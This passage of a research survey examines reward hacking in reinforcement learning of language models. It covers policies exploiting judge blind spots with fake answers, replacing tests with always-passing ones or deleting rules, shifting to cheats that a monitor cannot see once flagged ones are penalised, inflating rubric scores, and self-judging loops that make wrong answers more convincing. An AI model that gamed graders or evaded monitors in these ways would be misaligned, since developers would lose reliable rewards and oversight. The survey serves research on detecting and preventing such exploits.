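In all six runs, the policy first exploited the pattern with the higher exposure. The false-positive rate alone would have given the wrong prediction in the first four runs, and propensity alone would have done so in the last two. These runs are better evidence than the main ones because each has its own starting policy and the researchers committed to a prediction in advance. However, they chose pairs with a clear gap in exposure, so the runs do not show how well the method predicts which pattern comes first when exposures are nearly equal.

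### How soon exploitation begins

The predicted steps in the table come from a line the researchers fitted to the main runs. The onset step was almost exactly inversely proportional to exposure, at roughly 280 divided by exposure. A pattern that starts with four rewards per step would therefore reach onset around step 70, and one that starts with two would reach it around step 140.

This is consistent with a policy needing a roughly fixed number of rewards before a habit takes over. In the main runs, the patterns had been rewarded between 234 and 804 times by onset. Each reward made a pattern more common, so rewards came faster as training went on, but the pattern with the highest initial rate usually stayed ahead. To check the procedure, the researchers built a judge that accepted every answer outside the standard answer box. The policy began to exploit it at step 150, after about 300 accepted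 answers.

Every onset of exploitation in the table falls within its predicted range, but the ranges are wide. In all six runs, exploitation began earlier than the central estimate, at 62% to 73% of the predicted step. A developer who waited until the central estimate to start watching a run would have started too late.

No pattern with an exposure below 1.92 took off in any main run. Exploitation occurred in 12 of the 13 hard-problem runs where at least one pattern reached that threshold, and in none of the eight where no pattern did. The researchers set the threshold using the first four judges, and it correctly classified eight of the nine runs with the other three. One of those three judges was Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, whose only serious weakness in the audit was "{". The researchers predicted that a policy seeded with "{" at only 0.3% would not exploit this weakness, and it did not. The threshold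 applies to runs of 300 steps with 256 answers each, and a longer run would give slower patterns more time.

### Why exploitation occurred only on hard problems

On the easy problems, the policy exploited no patterns in any of the 12 runs, even though some had an exposure as high as 9.4. It exploited the judge in seven of the 12 matching runs on hard problems, which used the same judge and starting policy. The judges were equally strict on both sets, accepting 14.7% of fake answers on each.

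The difference probably depends on how often other answers to the same problem pass. On easy problems the vulnerable judges accepted over 60% of all answers, so a fake answer that passes 61% of the time is no better than average, and training does not make it more common. On hard problems the same fake answer is far above average, and when it passes, its advantage is about 2.6 times as large as on an easy problem.

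Turning off GRPO's division by the standard deviation would not remove this difference. Lyu and colleagues calculate that an accepted answer's reward would still be 0.77 to 0.81 above its group's average on hard problems and 0.33 to 0.39 above it on easy ones. They did not run the training without the division.

Exposure leaves out this competition because it counts rewards without accounting for the value of each one. The researchers also tried a score that multiplies propensity by the pattern's average advantage. It ranked the exploited pattern above the unexploited one 99.3% of the time, compared with 97.4% for exposure, mainly because it gave low scores to common but harmless patterns on easy problems. To compute this score, developers who already have the audit figures need only measure the share of the policy's ordinary answers that the judge accepts.

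The two sets of problems differ in more than difficulty, which weakens the comparison. They draw on two collections in different proportions, and the researchers did not train on sets from a single collection. The judges' overall acceptance rates showed the same gap within one collection, which makes difficulty the most likely explanation.

### Later takeovers

Exposure describes the policy at the start of training, but the policy sometimes replaces its first exploit later. In three of the six runs in the table, the second seeded pattern also took off, 10 to 130 steps after the first, and had displaced it by step 300. The second pattern's exposure before training was only 0.89 to 1.46, lower than that of any pattern that took off first.

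The judge accepted the later pattern more often than the earlier one in each of these cases and in the three other runs with a second takeover. This happens because GRPO compares each answer with the others in its group. At the start, most answers fail, so any pattern that the judge accepts reasonably often is above average, and the one that collects rewards fastest spreads. Once it fills most of each group, its own acceptance rate becomes the average. If that rate is 61%, a pattern that passes 90% of the time has a clear advantage, while further copies of the first pattern have almost none.

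Training can reinforce the second pattern only if the policy still writes it. In the first run in the table, the claim about unnamed theorems disappeared from the policy's answers before it could spread, while the "advanced algorithms" claim remained to the end. A policy can thus abandon a pattern early and never exploit it, even though the judge accepts it nearly every time. A developer who inspects only the final policy would not know how close the policy had come to exploiting it.

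### Policies without seeding

The policy exploited the judge, the most vulnerable of the first four, in all three seeded runs. Under the same conditions but without seeding, none of the three control policies exploited it within 300 steps. In another unseeded run, against Huang and colleagues' fine-tuned verifier, only five of the policy's 76,800 answers were recognizable fakes.

As expected, the policy exploited patterns more often at higher doses. In the runs with the first four judges, each dose applied to 112 combinations of run and pattern. The policy exploited none of these at 0.3%, two at 1.2% and seven at 4.0%. The trend fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.056), partly because all nine cases involved only four of the 14 patterns.

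Random sampling alone was a slow way for this small policy to find the known weaknesses. If the relation between exposure and onset held at natural rates, the policy would have needed more than 10,000 steps. That figure extrapolates far beyond the data, however, and the policies of Zhao and colleagues and of Huang and colleagues learned to submit empty answers much sooner, without any seeding. A run that shows no exploitation in 300 steps may be too short to reveal it.

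Something like seeding may also happen by accident. Lyu and colleagues cite work by Khalifa and colleagues on coding tasks, in which a fine-tuning set with about 1% cheating examples was enough for cheating to return during reinforcement learning. Developers often fine-tune on answers from other models, which can easily include a few bad ones. The deliberate seeding in these experiments was still heavier, at 3% or more.

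Another limit of the experiments is that the program that identified fake answers recognized only the 14 known kinds. It treated anything with a boxed answer or real mathematical work as an honest attempt. The program matched two human annotators on all 150 answers they labelled, but it would not have counted a policy that learned to write convincing wrong solutions as exploiting the judge. Wang found that kind of failure in judges without a reference answer. It has no fixed string for an audit to test, and nobody has shown that exposure can predict it.

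### Blocking one pattern at a time

A developer who discovers a blind spot will want to close it. Lyu and colleagues simulated such a fix in four of their additional runs by repeating an earlier run with one pattern masked, meaning that a rule rejected that pattern whatever the judge's verdict.

In two of the runs, the researchers masked what looked like the judge's worst weakness, the pattern it accepted most often. This didn't change which pattern the policy exploited, because the policy had been exploiting a different one all along.

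In the other two runs they masked the pattern that the policy had exploited first. The policy exploited another pattern instead, starting only 10 steps later in one run and 20 steps later in the other. In one run this was the pattern with the next-highest exposure, as predicted. In the other, the fake system notice had the next-highest exposure, but the judge accepted it only 30% of the time, barely above the 26% rate for the policy's answers overall, so it never spread. The policy instead exploited the "advanced algorithms" claim, which ranked third in exposure.

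Exposure therefore predicted the first exploit in three of the four masked runs, while the false-positive rate predicted it in none. Four runs are too few to show how reliable exposure is as a predictor, and propensity alone also got two right. The short delay is the more useful result. Several patterns had high enough exposure at the start, so when the leading one was masked, the policy exploited the next. To prevent exploitation, a developer would have to bring the exposure of every pattern below the level at which the policy can learn to exploit it, including any pattern that the audit missed.

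The seeded policies had many fake answers available, so masking may look less effective here than it would for a policy with only one. But similar displacement has appeared elsewhere.

Nagori (2026), in *Scrutinizing the Scrutinizer*, studied models that answer questions from retrieved documents. Judges for such models often have no reference answer and instead check whether the document supports what the model wrote. Nagori trained policies with GRPO and a related method, using wording-based scores that take little compute as a stand-in for these judges' criteria. Copying text from the document earned a high reward. Adding a penalty for bad formatting, a common defense against reward hacking, made copying much more common. In an experiment with six matched random seeds, the rate of word-for-word copying was 0.99 with the penalty and 0.27 when cleaning was the only defense.

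The copying reduced accuracy on PubMedQA, a set of questions about biomedical research. Counting only answers that the policies stated themselves, accuracy averaged 21%, down from 51% before training. Policies that copied more tended to be less accurate. A judge checking for support in the document would still rate the copied text as highly faithful. Some responses kept their answers because the policy stated its conclusion before it began copying. Another habit, repeating the question inside tags, did not reduce accuracy. The policies never trained against the judges, so the experiment shows how a penalty can redirect a policy under a simple automatic reward. It does not show whether the same penalty would have this effect with a model judge as the reward.

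*Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) similarly found that policies writing long answers from retrieved sources exploited faithfulness rewards by copying. Common defenses only moved the exploit elsewhere.

### Penalizing what a monitor can see

Many training setups include a *monitor*, a second check that looks for signs of cheating. The simplest way to use it is to lower the reward whenever it flags something. But the monitor has blind spots too, and once its output affects the reward, the policy can get more reward by exploiting them.

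*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this with Qwen3-8B on an arithmetic game. The policy had to combine given numbers to reach a target, using each number once, and submit both its solution and the code that tests it. It received the full reward if the solution passed the submitted test, so it could cheat by replacing the test with one that always passes, deleting the rule against reusing numbers, or substituting an easier problem. The monitor caught every test that always passes and nothing else.

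Without a penalty, the policy used such tests in most of its answers. Adding a penalty eliminated them, but the policy instead deleted the rule about reusing numbers in about 26% of answers, which the monitor did not detect as cheating. Changing the size of the penalty made little difference.

The replacement cheat is the one we would expect from Lyu and colleagues' account. Before reinforcement learning, 2.0% of answers used a test that always passes, 1.6% deleted the rule and 0.8% substituted an easier problem. Every successful cheat earned the full reward, and once the penalty had removed the always-passing test, deleting the rule was the most common cheat left to reinforce. Ward and colleagues did not set out to test this account, and one environment is not enough to settle whether it is right.

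The same pattern appeared in six toy environments with a much smaller model. In one, the policy answered simple questions and received a small bonus for adding "indeed", "actually", "exactly" or "quite" when the question was about color. The monitor flagged all of these words except "indeed". After training with a penalty for flagged answers, the policy consistently wrote "indeed". Across the six environments, discarding flagged answers so that the policy never learned from them had much the same effect as penalizing them.

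### Storing exploits in parameters that can be removed

Ward and colleagues' alternative, GRAFT, leaves the reward unchanged and uses the monitor to decide which parts of the network learn from an answer. They freeze the policy's original weights and add two small sets of new neurons, called *adapters*, to every layer. The *retain* adapter is meant to hold what the policy should learn, and the *forget* adapter to hold the cheating.

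During training, the policy writes its answers with both adapters switched on. If the monitor doesn't flag an answer, both adapters learn from it. If the monitor does flag it, only the forget adapter learns from it, with an update twice as large. Without the doubling, the total update would be smaller and flagged cheating would spread more slowly than unflagged cheating, which would again train the policy to evade the monitor. At regular intervals, the researchers also train the retain adapter alone on separate tasks where cheating is impossible, so that it works without the forget adapter. They delete the forget adapter when training ends.

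In the arithmetic game, the policy with both adapters cheated in up to 38% of answers, always in the way the monitor could detect. After the researchers deleted the forget adapter, 1.6% of answers contained any kind of cheating, compared with 4.7% before reinforcement learning. On a version of the game where cheating was impossible, the share of problems the policy solved was roughly 16 percentage points higher than at the start. When the researchers trained both adapters on every answer and then deleted one, the policy still cheated about 22% of the time, so much of the reduction came from training the adapters on different sets of answers.

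GRPO's relative rewards help explain why the undetected cheats never spread. A policy that already earns the full reward with a test that always passes gains nothing by deleting a rule instead. But masking and penalties remove the reward for the leading exploit, which makes other exploits more valuable by comparison.

This explanation depends on the monitor catching the exploit that the policy reaches first. In the arithmetic game, the detectable cheat was also the most common one before training. If the undetectable cheat had been the most common, both adapters would have learned from it, and deleting one might not have removed it. The toy environments are more encouraging. In some of them, the policy kept producing undetected cheats throughout training, but deleting the forget adapter still removed most of the cheating. Ward and colleagues suggest that the adapter had learned something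 general about cheating from the detected cases, but they call their evidence weak.

The researchers also tried the method on Qwen3-32B without reinforcement learning, by training it to imitate recorded attempts at programming tasks. Half of the recordings contained cheating, and they labelled only a fifth of these. When prompted to cheat, the GRAFT version never did, while a model trained on data with all the cheating removed cheated about 30% of the time. However, the researchers trained each version only once, and they labelled cases at random, which makes the problem easier than if a monitor always missed the same kind of cheating.

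Policies trained with GRAFT often did worse at the intended task than policies trained with a penalty. GRAFT also fails if the policy comes to cheat every time, because the retain adapter then has no honest answers to learn from. This happened in one version of a toy sorting task, where a penalty worked slightly better. When only half of the prompts in the arithmetic game allowed cheating, a simpler method called *inoculation prompting* did as well as GRAFT. It adds an instruction encouraging or permitting the bad behavior to the prompt during training, then removes the instruction afterwards.

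Ward and colleagues used only simple rules as monitors in the reinforcement-learning experiments, and they chose environments where penalties were known to fail. They did not test GRAFT with a language model as the monitor. A language model's blind spots would be harder to list in advance and might change with the wording of an answer.

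## Rubric judges with planted and natural biases

Most of the experiments so far used tasks with a known right answer, so the researchers could count how many wrong answers a judge accepted. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 56.4% of everyday language model use is open-ended, such as advice, explanations and fiction, and so has no such answer. Developers often train on these tasks with a rubric judge, which checks each response against a list of criteria. Each criterion usually has a weight, and the reward is the weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight. Physicians wrote the criteria for each conversation in HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations that several of these studies use.

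A rubric makes it easy to see why an answer scored well, but checking whether it deserved the score is expensive. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran their gold judge only every 20 steps because it cost 20 times as much per token as the training judge. Checks by people are rarer still. Motwani and colleagues had people compare a trained model's stories with the original model's, and the trained model won 70.5% of the time. Such a comparison can show that training helped, but not when a policy starts to exploit its judge.

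### Planting one bias at a time

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) avoids this difficulty by planting a bias. (The paper is separate from Wang's study of judges without reference answers.) In its environment, CHERRL, one judge scores each answer against the rubric on a scale from 0 to 1, and a second judge adds 0.5 if it finds a planted feature. The policy trains on the sum, while the researchers record the two parts separately.

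They call the first score "clean", but it comes from an ordinary language model, Qwen3.5-27B, which may have biases of its own. To check it, two of the researchers graded answers from 24 sampled steps, and their scores differed from the clean score by 0.095 on average.

The four planted features were particular words, a warm tone, self-praise and a rigid three-part format. The favored words were variants of "feel free to ask" on HealthBench and of "empower" on VerInstruct, a set of instruction-following tasks. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on all eight combinations of feature and task set.

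The researchers place onset at the first step where two measures both reach their thresholds. One is the average gap between the full reward and the clean score. Because the bonus is 0.5, a gap of 0.10 means that about 20% of answers earned it. The other is the share of answers scoring at least 0.99 in which a text-matching rule finds the feature. The researchers smooth both measures over five steps and try 12 pairs of thresholds. They take the most common result as the onset and use the earliest and latest as its range.

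Neither measure requires the clean score to fall. Onset is therefore when the feature becomes common, which may be before or after quality starts to decline.

| Task set and planted feature | Onset step (range) | Odds ratio | Test score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, tone | 68 (68–79) | 1.02 | 43.2 |
| HealthBench, words | 91 (91–95) | 0.91 | 44.4 |
| VerInstruct, words | 116 (115–161) | 1.09 | 27.3 |
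| VerInstruct, format | 301 (301–443) | 0.86 | 27.3 |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 460 (460–466) | 0.57 | 36.1 |
| VerInstruct, self-praise | 478 (478–492) | 0.53 | 23.7 |
| VerInstruct, tone | no hacking | – | – |
| HealthBench, format | no hacking | – | – |

The last column gives HealthBench scores for policies trained on HealthBench, and scores on IFBench, another instruction-following test, for policies trained on VerInstruct. Training without a planted bias raised the HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4 and the IFBench score from 31.7 to 33.3. All six policies that exploited a bias scored lower than the policies trained without a planted one. The three trained on VerInstruct ended below the untrained model, as did the self-praising policy trained on HealthBench. The other two HealthBench policies still improved slightly, so a policy can exploit its judge and learn something useful in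 the same run.

### Discoverability and the odds ratio

Wang and colleagues use *discoverability* for how early a policy begins to exploit a bias. They argue that it depends on how closely the planted feature correlates with good answers. To measure this, they took the answers from the first 60 steps, before any onset, and counted those with a clean score above 0.5 as good. The *odds ratio* is the odds that a good answer contains the feature, divided by the odds that a bad one does. At a ratio of 1, the feature is equally common in both. At 0.53, if 10% of bad answers praised themselves, about 5.6% of good ones would.

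The idea makes sense because GRPO reinforces whole answers, so a feature that usually appears in poor answers loses part of its bonus and should spread more slowly.

In the six runs with hacking, higher odds ratios tended to go with earlier onsets, and within each task set they always did. The rank correlation is −0.83, but with so few runs, about 6% of random orderings would give one at least as strong in either direction. Four of the six ratios are close to 1, so much of the pattern comes from self-praise starting late on both task sets.

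The researchers' follow-up runs mostly count against the claim. They repeated the HealthBench word bias and the VerInstruct format bias with bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0, and calculated odds ratios over the first 30 steps as well as the first 60. Including the original bonus, there were three bonus sizes and two time windows, or six comparisons. The policy always exploited the word bias more than 180 steps before the format bias, but the word bias had the higher odds ratio in only one of the six.

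Wang and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the relationship holds at every bonus size. Within each setting, larger bonuses went with higher 30-step ratios and earlier onsets, but the larger bonus alone could explain the earlier onset.

The odds ratio also doesn't measure how common a feature is at the start, so a feature that is equally common in good and bad answers may be rare in both. Wang and colleagues suggest that rarity explains the two runs without hacking, as Lyu and colleagues' concept of exposure would predict. Wang and colleagues did not extend those runs to see whether hacking appeared later, and they left both out of the odds-ratio comparison.

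The ratio may be a better indicator of damage than of timing. Self-praise had the lowest ratio on both task sets and led to the lowest test scores. If self-praise mostly accompanies poor answers, rewarding it also reinforces whatever else is wrong with them. This is only a possibility, because each setting was run once.

### Exploitability and the difficulty of the feature

*Exploitability* is how quickly the policy increases its use of a feature after onset. In five of the six runs, use of the feature rose by at least 40% over the next 100 steps. The exception was the three-part format on VerInstruct. Wang and colleagues suspected that a small model finds this format hard to produce, so they asked Qwen3-4B for each feature directly, 300 times. It produced the words every time, the tone 99% of the time, self-praise 95% of the time and the format only 66% of the time.

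This explanation is reasonable, but it is based on a single slow run. The format may also have conflicted with some of the instructions in VerInstruct, which would make it a disadvantage to use even where it was easy to write.

Raising the bonus from 0.3 to 1.0 barely changed how fast the format spread. Its share of answers took 140 to 143 steps to grow from 20% to 30% at every bonus size. The researchers conclude that difficulty determines the speed. Another possibility is that the policy used more three-part answers because the clean judge scored them higher, and the bonus did not cause the increase. Counting such answers in the run without a planted bias would help settle this. The bonus did have some effect on the HealthBench word bias, whose share took 29 steps to grow from 20% to 60% with the smallest bonus and about 20 with the larger ones.

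### Finding the onset in training logs

Outside an experiment, developers have no clean score to compare with. Wang and colleagues therefore built an agent that looks for onset in an ordinary training log of prompts, answers, rubrics and total rewards. The agent compares early answers with late ones, guesses what has changed and writes small programs to count it. It then narrows the search to the steps where the count rises.

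The agent, running on Qwen3.5-plus, missed the reference onset by 20 steps on average. Four of its six estimates fell within the reference range, and the other two were five and six steps too early. Claude Code, a general coding agent, was off by 33 steps on average with the same Qwen model and by 45 to 70 with three Claude models. A simpler monitor, which read three answers at each of 16 evenly spaced steps, failed to detect the hacking in three of the six runs.

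The agent sometimes located the start of the hacking correctly but misidentified the exploit. With another Qwen model, it placed the onset of self-praise on HealthBench to within one step but described the exploit as a format template. All six logs contained hacking, so the test can't measure how often the agent raises false alarms. Planted phrases are also easy to detect because a program can count them.

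Some natural exploits are just as visible. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), policies learned without any planted bias to claim that their answers were correct, and a rubric judge could give such answers high scores. A stricter prompt requires the judge to quote the answer for every content criterion it marks as met, and a further check removes the credit if the quotation is missing or is only a heading.

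### Weak and strong judges without planted biases

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied exploits that are much harder to count. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions. For each field, they trained it once with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and once with the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B. They used a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 as the gold check.

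To find the judge's mistakes, they gave the panel the same rubric as the judge and looked for criteria on which the two disagreed. To find faults in the rubric, they had the panel compare the trained and original models' answers with and without the rubric. If the panel's preference changes without the rubric, the rubric is rewarding something other than overall quality.

To measure the judge's mistakes, Mahmoud and colleagues identified, every 25 steps, the criteria the judge had started crediting since the previous check. They then calculated what share of these, by weight, all three panel members rejected.

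| Field | Training judge | Agreement with panel before training | New credits that the whole panel rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | GPT-4o-mini | 83% | rose from 39% to 65% |
| Medicine | GPT-OSS-120B | 92% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science | GPT-4o-mini | 76% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Science | GPT-OSS-120B | 92% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the medical run with GPT-4o-mini, almost two-thirds of the policy's apparent new gains were mistakes by the judge. Part of the rise in this share may reflect slower learning, because mistakes make up a larger share of new credits when there are fewer real improvements. But the policy also got worse on HealthBench, a separate test, where its score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200 and then lost about a fifth of that gain by step 450. The policy trained with the stronger judge reached 0.319 and stayed close to it. With GPT-4o-mini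 as the judge, the share of rejected credits rose by about 25 percentage points whether the policy had 7, 14 or 32 billion parameters.

The stronger judge's remaining error rate is hard to interpret. On a separate set of answers graded by human experts, GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the experts about as well as the panel members did. Some of the credits that the panel rejected may therefore reflect ordinary disagreement between similarly good graders.

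Mahmoud and colleagues used a model to sort 53,447 of the wrongly credited criteria. In 36% of cases, the answer met only some of a criterion's several requirements. In 35%, the judge gave credit for something the answer left unsaid or unsupported. In the remaining 29%, the answer covered the right topic or a related idea but did not make the required claim. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, but the proportions were nearly the same for both judges and barely changed during training. The policies increasingly wrote answers that came close to meeting a criterion, whereas Lyu and colleagues' policies settled on a single phrase that won credit.

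Some judges appear to credit answers even after the content that met the criterion is removed. In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) had GPT-5.5 remove everything that satisfied the criterion from 1,000 answers that a judge had credited, leaving only general statements. GPT-4o-mini still credited 82% of the answers, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini credited 70%. When the researchers instead removed the general statements and kept the required content, the judges credited 93% and 95%, respectively. The required content therefore made some difference, but most of the credit did not depend on it.

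Running a panel of frontier models throughout training is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also looked for a warning sign in the policy. They had the policy generate answers with the rubric in its context, then measured how much less probability it assigned to those answers when the rubric was removed. This difference shrinks as the policy learns to meet the criteria without being given the rubric. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the difference stopped shrinking partway through training, within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. The judge's score kept rising until the end of training or close to it.

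### What the stronger judge did not fix

The stronger judge applied the medical rubrics fairly well, but training against it still made the answers worse in most respects. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it had the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when it did not. On a seven-point scale, the trained policy's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

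A stronger judge limited the loss in overall quality. Across the four runs, quality fell by 0.95 points with the stronger judge and 2.26 with the weaker one in medicine, and by 0.31 and 1.65 points in science.

Mahmoud and colleagues attribute the remaining loss to the content of the rubrics. Criteria that reward an answer for including something carried 90.2% of the weight, while criteria about avoiding errors or unwanted content carried only 8.6%. Listing the facts an answer should mention is much easier than listing every way it could mislead. During training, the share of inclusion criteria the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while its score on the avoidance criteria fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Its answers became nearly three times as long and contained more false claims.

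HealthBench's rubrics give more weight (22.5%) to avoiding faults. On HealthBench questions, the same policy's overall quality fell by only 0.24 points. This fits the explanation, but the questions also differ.

The panel's verdicts without a rubric were not neutral either, because the prompt asked about conciseness and told the models to score a long answer with several errors below a short, accurate one. That standard is sensible, but it penalizes the kind of answer the trained policy writes. No people compared the answers, and each setting had only one training run.

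### Changing how the criteria count

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) offers another explanation, that the problem comes from adding up the scores for each criterion. A policy that misses the most important point can make up the lost reward by meeting several easy criteria. The paper tested this before any training by editing the original model's medical answers. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9.

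Training Qwen3-4B on these rewards raised its score on HealthBench's conversation-specific criteria from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate criteria that physicians had agreed on fell from 54.1 to 26.0. In response to "My baby has a fever", the trained policy wrote more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria.

The researchers then grouped the training criteria without rewording them, and gave credit only when an answer met every criterion in a group. This recovered about a third of the loss. Having the judge give one overall score for the whole list recovered nearly 40%, while making the answers 42% shorter recovered almost nothing. Adding up criteria is therefore part of the problem in medicine, but most of the loss remained under every alternative. The effect also depends on the subject, since ordinary rubric training raised the corresponding score by 16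 points in writing tasks.

Yang and colleagues kept the sum but randomly left out some criteria at each step, so that no shortcut would raise the reward every time. Without this change, the gold score of their 8-billion-parameter policy on hard HealthBench questions peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. On science questions, the gold score fell 21.5 points from its peak without the change, and 16.4 points when they left out about half of the criteria.

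Motwani and colleagues instead start with one criterion and add another every 100 steps, giving the newest criterion half of the total weight. Their judge, a frozen copy of the original model, compares answers in pairs. With GPT-5.2 as the evaluator, the trained policy's stories beat the original model's 73.9% of the time, compared with 57.5% for a policy trained with a fixed rubric and separate scores for each answer. The method changes both the rubric and the form of judging, so this comparison can't show how much each contributed. People also preferred its stories, which is stronger evidence than another model's judgment, but this result comes from creative writing, where rubric training may be less prone to the losses seen in medicine.

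## Models that train on their own judgments

A developer who has neither an answer key nor a stronger model to act as judge can have a model grade its own answers. This is inexpensive and needs few human labels, but the policy and the judge are likely to share misconceptions. If a model often makes a mistake because it has learned something false, it will probably mark that mistake as correct when grading.

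### The self-rewarding loop of 2024

*Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a training loop that several later methods build on. The researchers fine-tuned Meta's open model Llama 2 70B on 3,200 instructions with human-written answers and 1,630 grading examples. The model then wrote four answers to each new prompt and scored each one out of 5, averaging three grading attempts. The researchers paired the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each prompt and trained the model on these pairs with *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which makes the preferred answer in each pair more probable relative to the other. The updated model then wrote and graded the answers for the next round.

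| Iteration | Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo | Average answer length (characters) | Agreement with human rankings of answer pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (before self-rewarding) | 9.94% | 1,092 | 78.7% |
| 2 | 15.38% | 1,552 | 80.4% |
| 3 | 20.44% | 2,552 | 81.7% |

The win rate doubled and the model became a slightly better grader, but its answers also became more than twice as long. GPT-4 judged the wins, and Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that length may have influenced its decisions. They also favored the later versions when they compared answers to 50 instructions themselves, without knowing which model wrote each answer. But accuracy on school math word problems fell from 60.3% to 57.7%. Yuan and colleagues left open whether reward hacking could occur in their loop.

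*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) repeated the loop with Llama-3-8B-Instruct and described the growth in answer length as an explosion. To correct this, it treated answers with similar scores as equally good, then preferred the shortest of the best and rejected the longest of the worst. With this change, self-rewarding still raised the model's length-adjusted win rate from 22.9% to 35.5%, so the benefit did not come from length alone.

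In the same study, the model then compared its own judgments and learned from the ones it preferred. This raised the win rate further, to 39.4%, but the grading got worse in another way. When two judgments of the same answer gave different scores, the model preferred the higher score 63% of the time at first and 98% of the time one round later. After two rounds, the average score had risen from 4.1 to over 4.7 out of 5, which left little room to tell good answers from better ones.

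Training can also do without a separate judge by rewarding whichever final answer is most common among the policy's own attempts. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) predicts that this will help as long as the majority answer is right more often than a single attempt. But a policy can also learn to make its attempts agree without making them right. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) shows a small model trained this way on science questions. It worked out the correct result in its reasoning but gave 0 as its final answer to unrelated problems. It received the full reward because all its attempts agreed.

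### Zhou's audit of a self-judging model

Yuan and colleagues had no ground truth against which to check open-ended answers. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) used GSM8K, a set of school math word problems whose numerical answers a program can check. In each round, Qwen3-4B wrote four answers to each of 128 training questions and judged them without seeing the correct results. DPO then trained the model to prefer the answers it had accepted over those it had rejected.

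Zhou deliberately kept the policy's accuracy low by turning off its reasoning mode and requiring a short structured reply. In this format the model solved about a fifth of the problems, compared with 93% when it acted as an independent solver. Averaged over three runs, the judge's pass rate on 1,319 test problems rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed at about 20%.

The pass rate could have risen because the judge became more lenient or because the wrong answers became more convincing. To find out which, Zhou had the original, unchanged judge grade answers to 128 of the test problems from before and after training. Its false-positive rate rose from 65% to 89%, so the answers themselves had changed. The wrong answers it accepted were shorter than before and were tidy solutions with arithmetic mistakes.

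A control run kept the algorithm (DPO) and the data the same but used the gold check as the reward. Accuracy rose by three percentage points, and the gap between the judge's pass rate and accuracy changed by less than one point. The exploitation therefore came from the judge's verdicts, not from DPO.

The policy did not exploit the judge in every run, however. When Zhou used Google's Gemma-3-12B as both policy and judge, the pass rate rose by 16 to 21 points in three of five runs but not in the other two. Accuracy hardly changed in any of them. The runs started from the same model, so chance differences in training were enough to determine whether the policy exploited the judge.

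### Why low accuracy leaves room for exploitation

Simple arithmetic shows how large the gap can get. Let a be the policy's accuracy, f the judge's false-positive rate and m its false-negative rate, the share of correct answers it rejects. The judge passes a share 1 − m of the correct answers and a share f of the wrong ones:

pass rate = a(1 − m) + (1 − a)f

Subtracting the accuracy a from both sides gives the gap:

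gap = (1 − a)f − am

The gap grows when wrong answers pass and shrinks when correct answers fail. Before training, Zhou's figures were a = 0.209, f = 0.651 and m = 0.036. The formula gives 0.791 × 0.651 − 0.209 × 0.036 = 0.507, which matches the difference between the pass rate of 0.716 and the accuracy of 0.209. After training, with a = 0.202, f = 0.906 and m = 0.035, the formula gives a gap of 0.716. This is slightly below the measured gap of 0.735, probably because the error rates come from the run with the weakest exploitation, while the measured gap is an average of three runs.

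The pass rate f cannot exceed 1, so the gap cannot exceed 1 − a. Zhou presents this limit as a falsifiable prediction and checks it in several settings, using the accuracy before training. Checked this way, the limit could fail only if accuracy dropped during training. How close the gap comes to the limit is more informative.

| Policy and task | Accuracy before training | Largest possible gap | Gap after training | False-positive rate after training |
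|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, school mathematics, no reasoning | 20.9% | 79.1 points | 73.5 points | 90.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, school mathematics, no reasoning | 32.0% | 68.0 points | 62.0 points | 93.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, school mathematics, with reasoning | 83.6% | 16.4 points | 8.6 points | 54.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, questions about common misconceptions | 89.3% | 10.7 points | −4.1 points | – |

The two bottom rows are evidence that self-judging is not always cause for alarm, because a policy that is usually right gives the judge few wrong answers to accept. On the questions about misconceptions, the judge passed fewer answers than were correct. But a judge can be bad at catching mistakes even when the gap is small. In the run with reasoning, the judge accepted more than half of the wrong answers.

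Low accuracy also occurs without any artificial restriction. Qwen3-1.7B, with its reasoning switched on, solved 30% of a set of recent programming problems. Before any training, it judged its own solutions correct at a rate 27.5 percentage points above its true success rate. On difficult competition mathematics, Qwen3-4B solved 64% of problems and the gap was only 8.6 points, so the gap depends on how hard a task is for the particular policy. Lyu and colleagues similarly saw exploitation only on problems that their policy seldom solved.

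### Errors that fool other judges

A natural defense is to use a judge from another developer, which might not share the policy's misconceptions. Zhou had several other models grade the answers Qwen3-4B wrote before and after training against its own verdicts. The figures below come from one run.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, before and after | Correct answers accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|
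| Qwen3-4B (the policy's own judge) | 65% → 91% | 96% → 97% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% → 77% | 95% → 93% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% → 92% | 97% → 97% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% → 57% | 75% → 65% |
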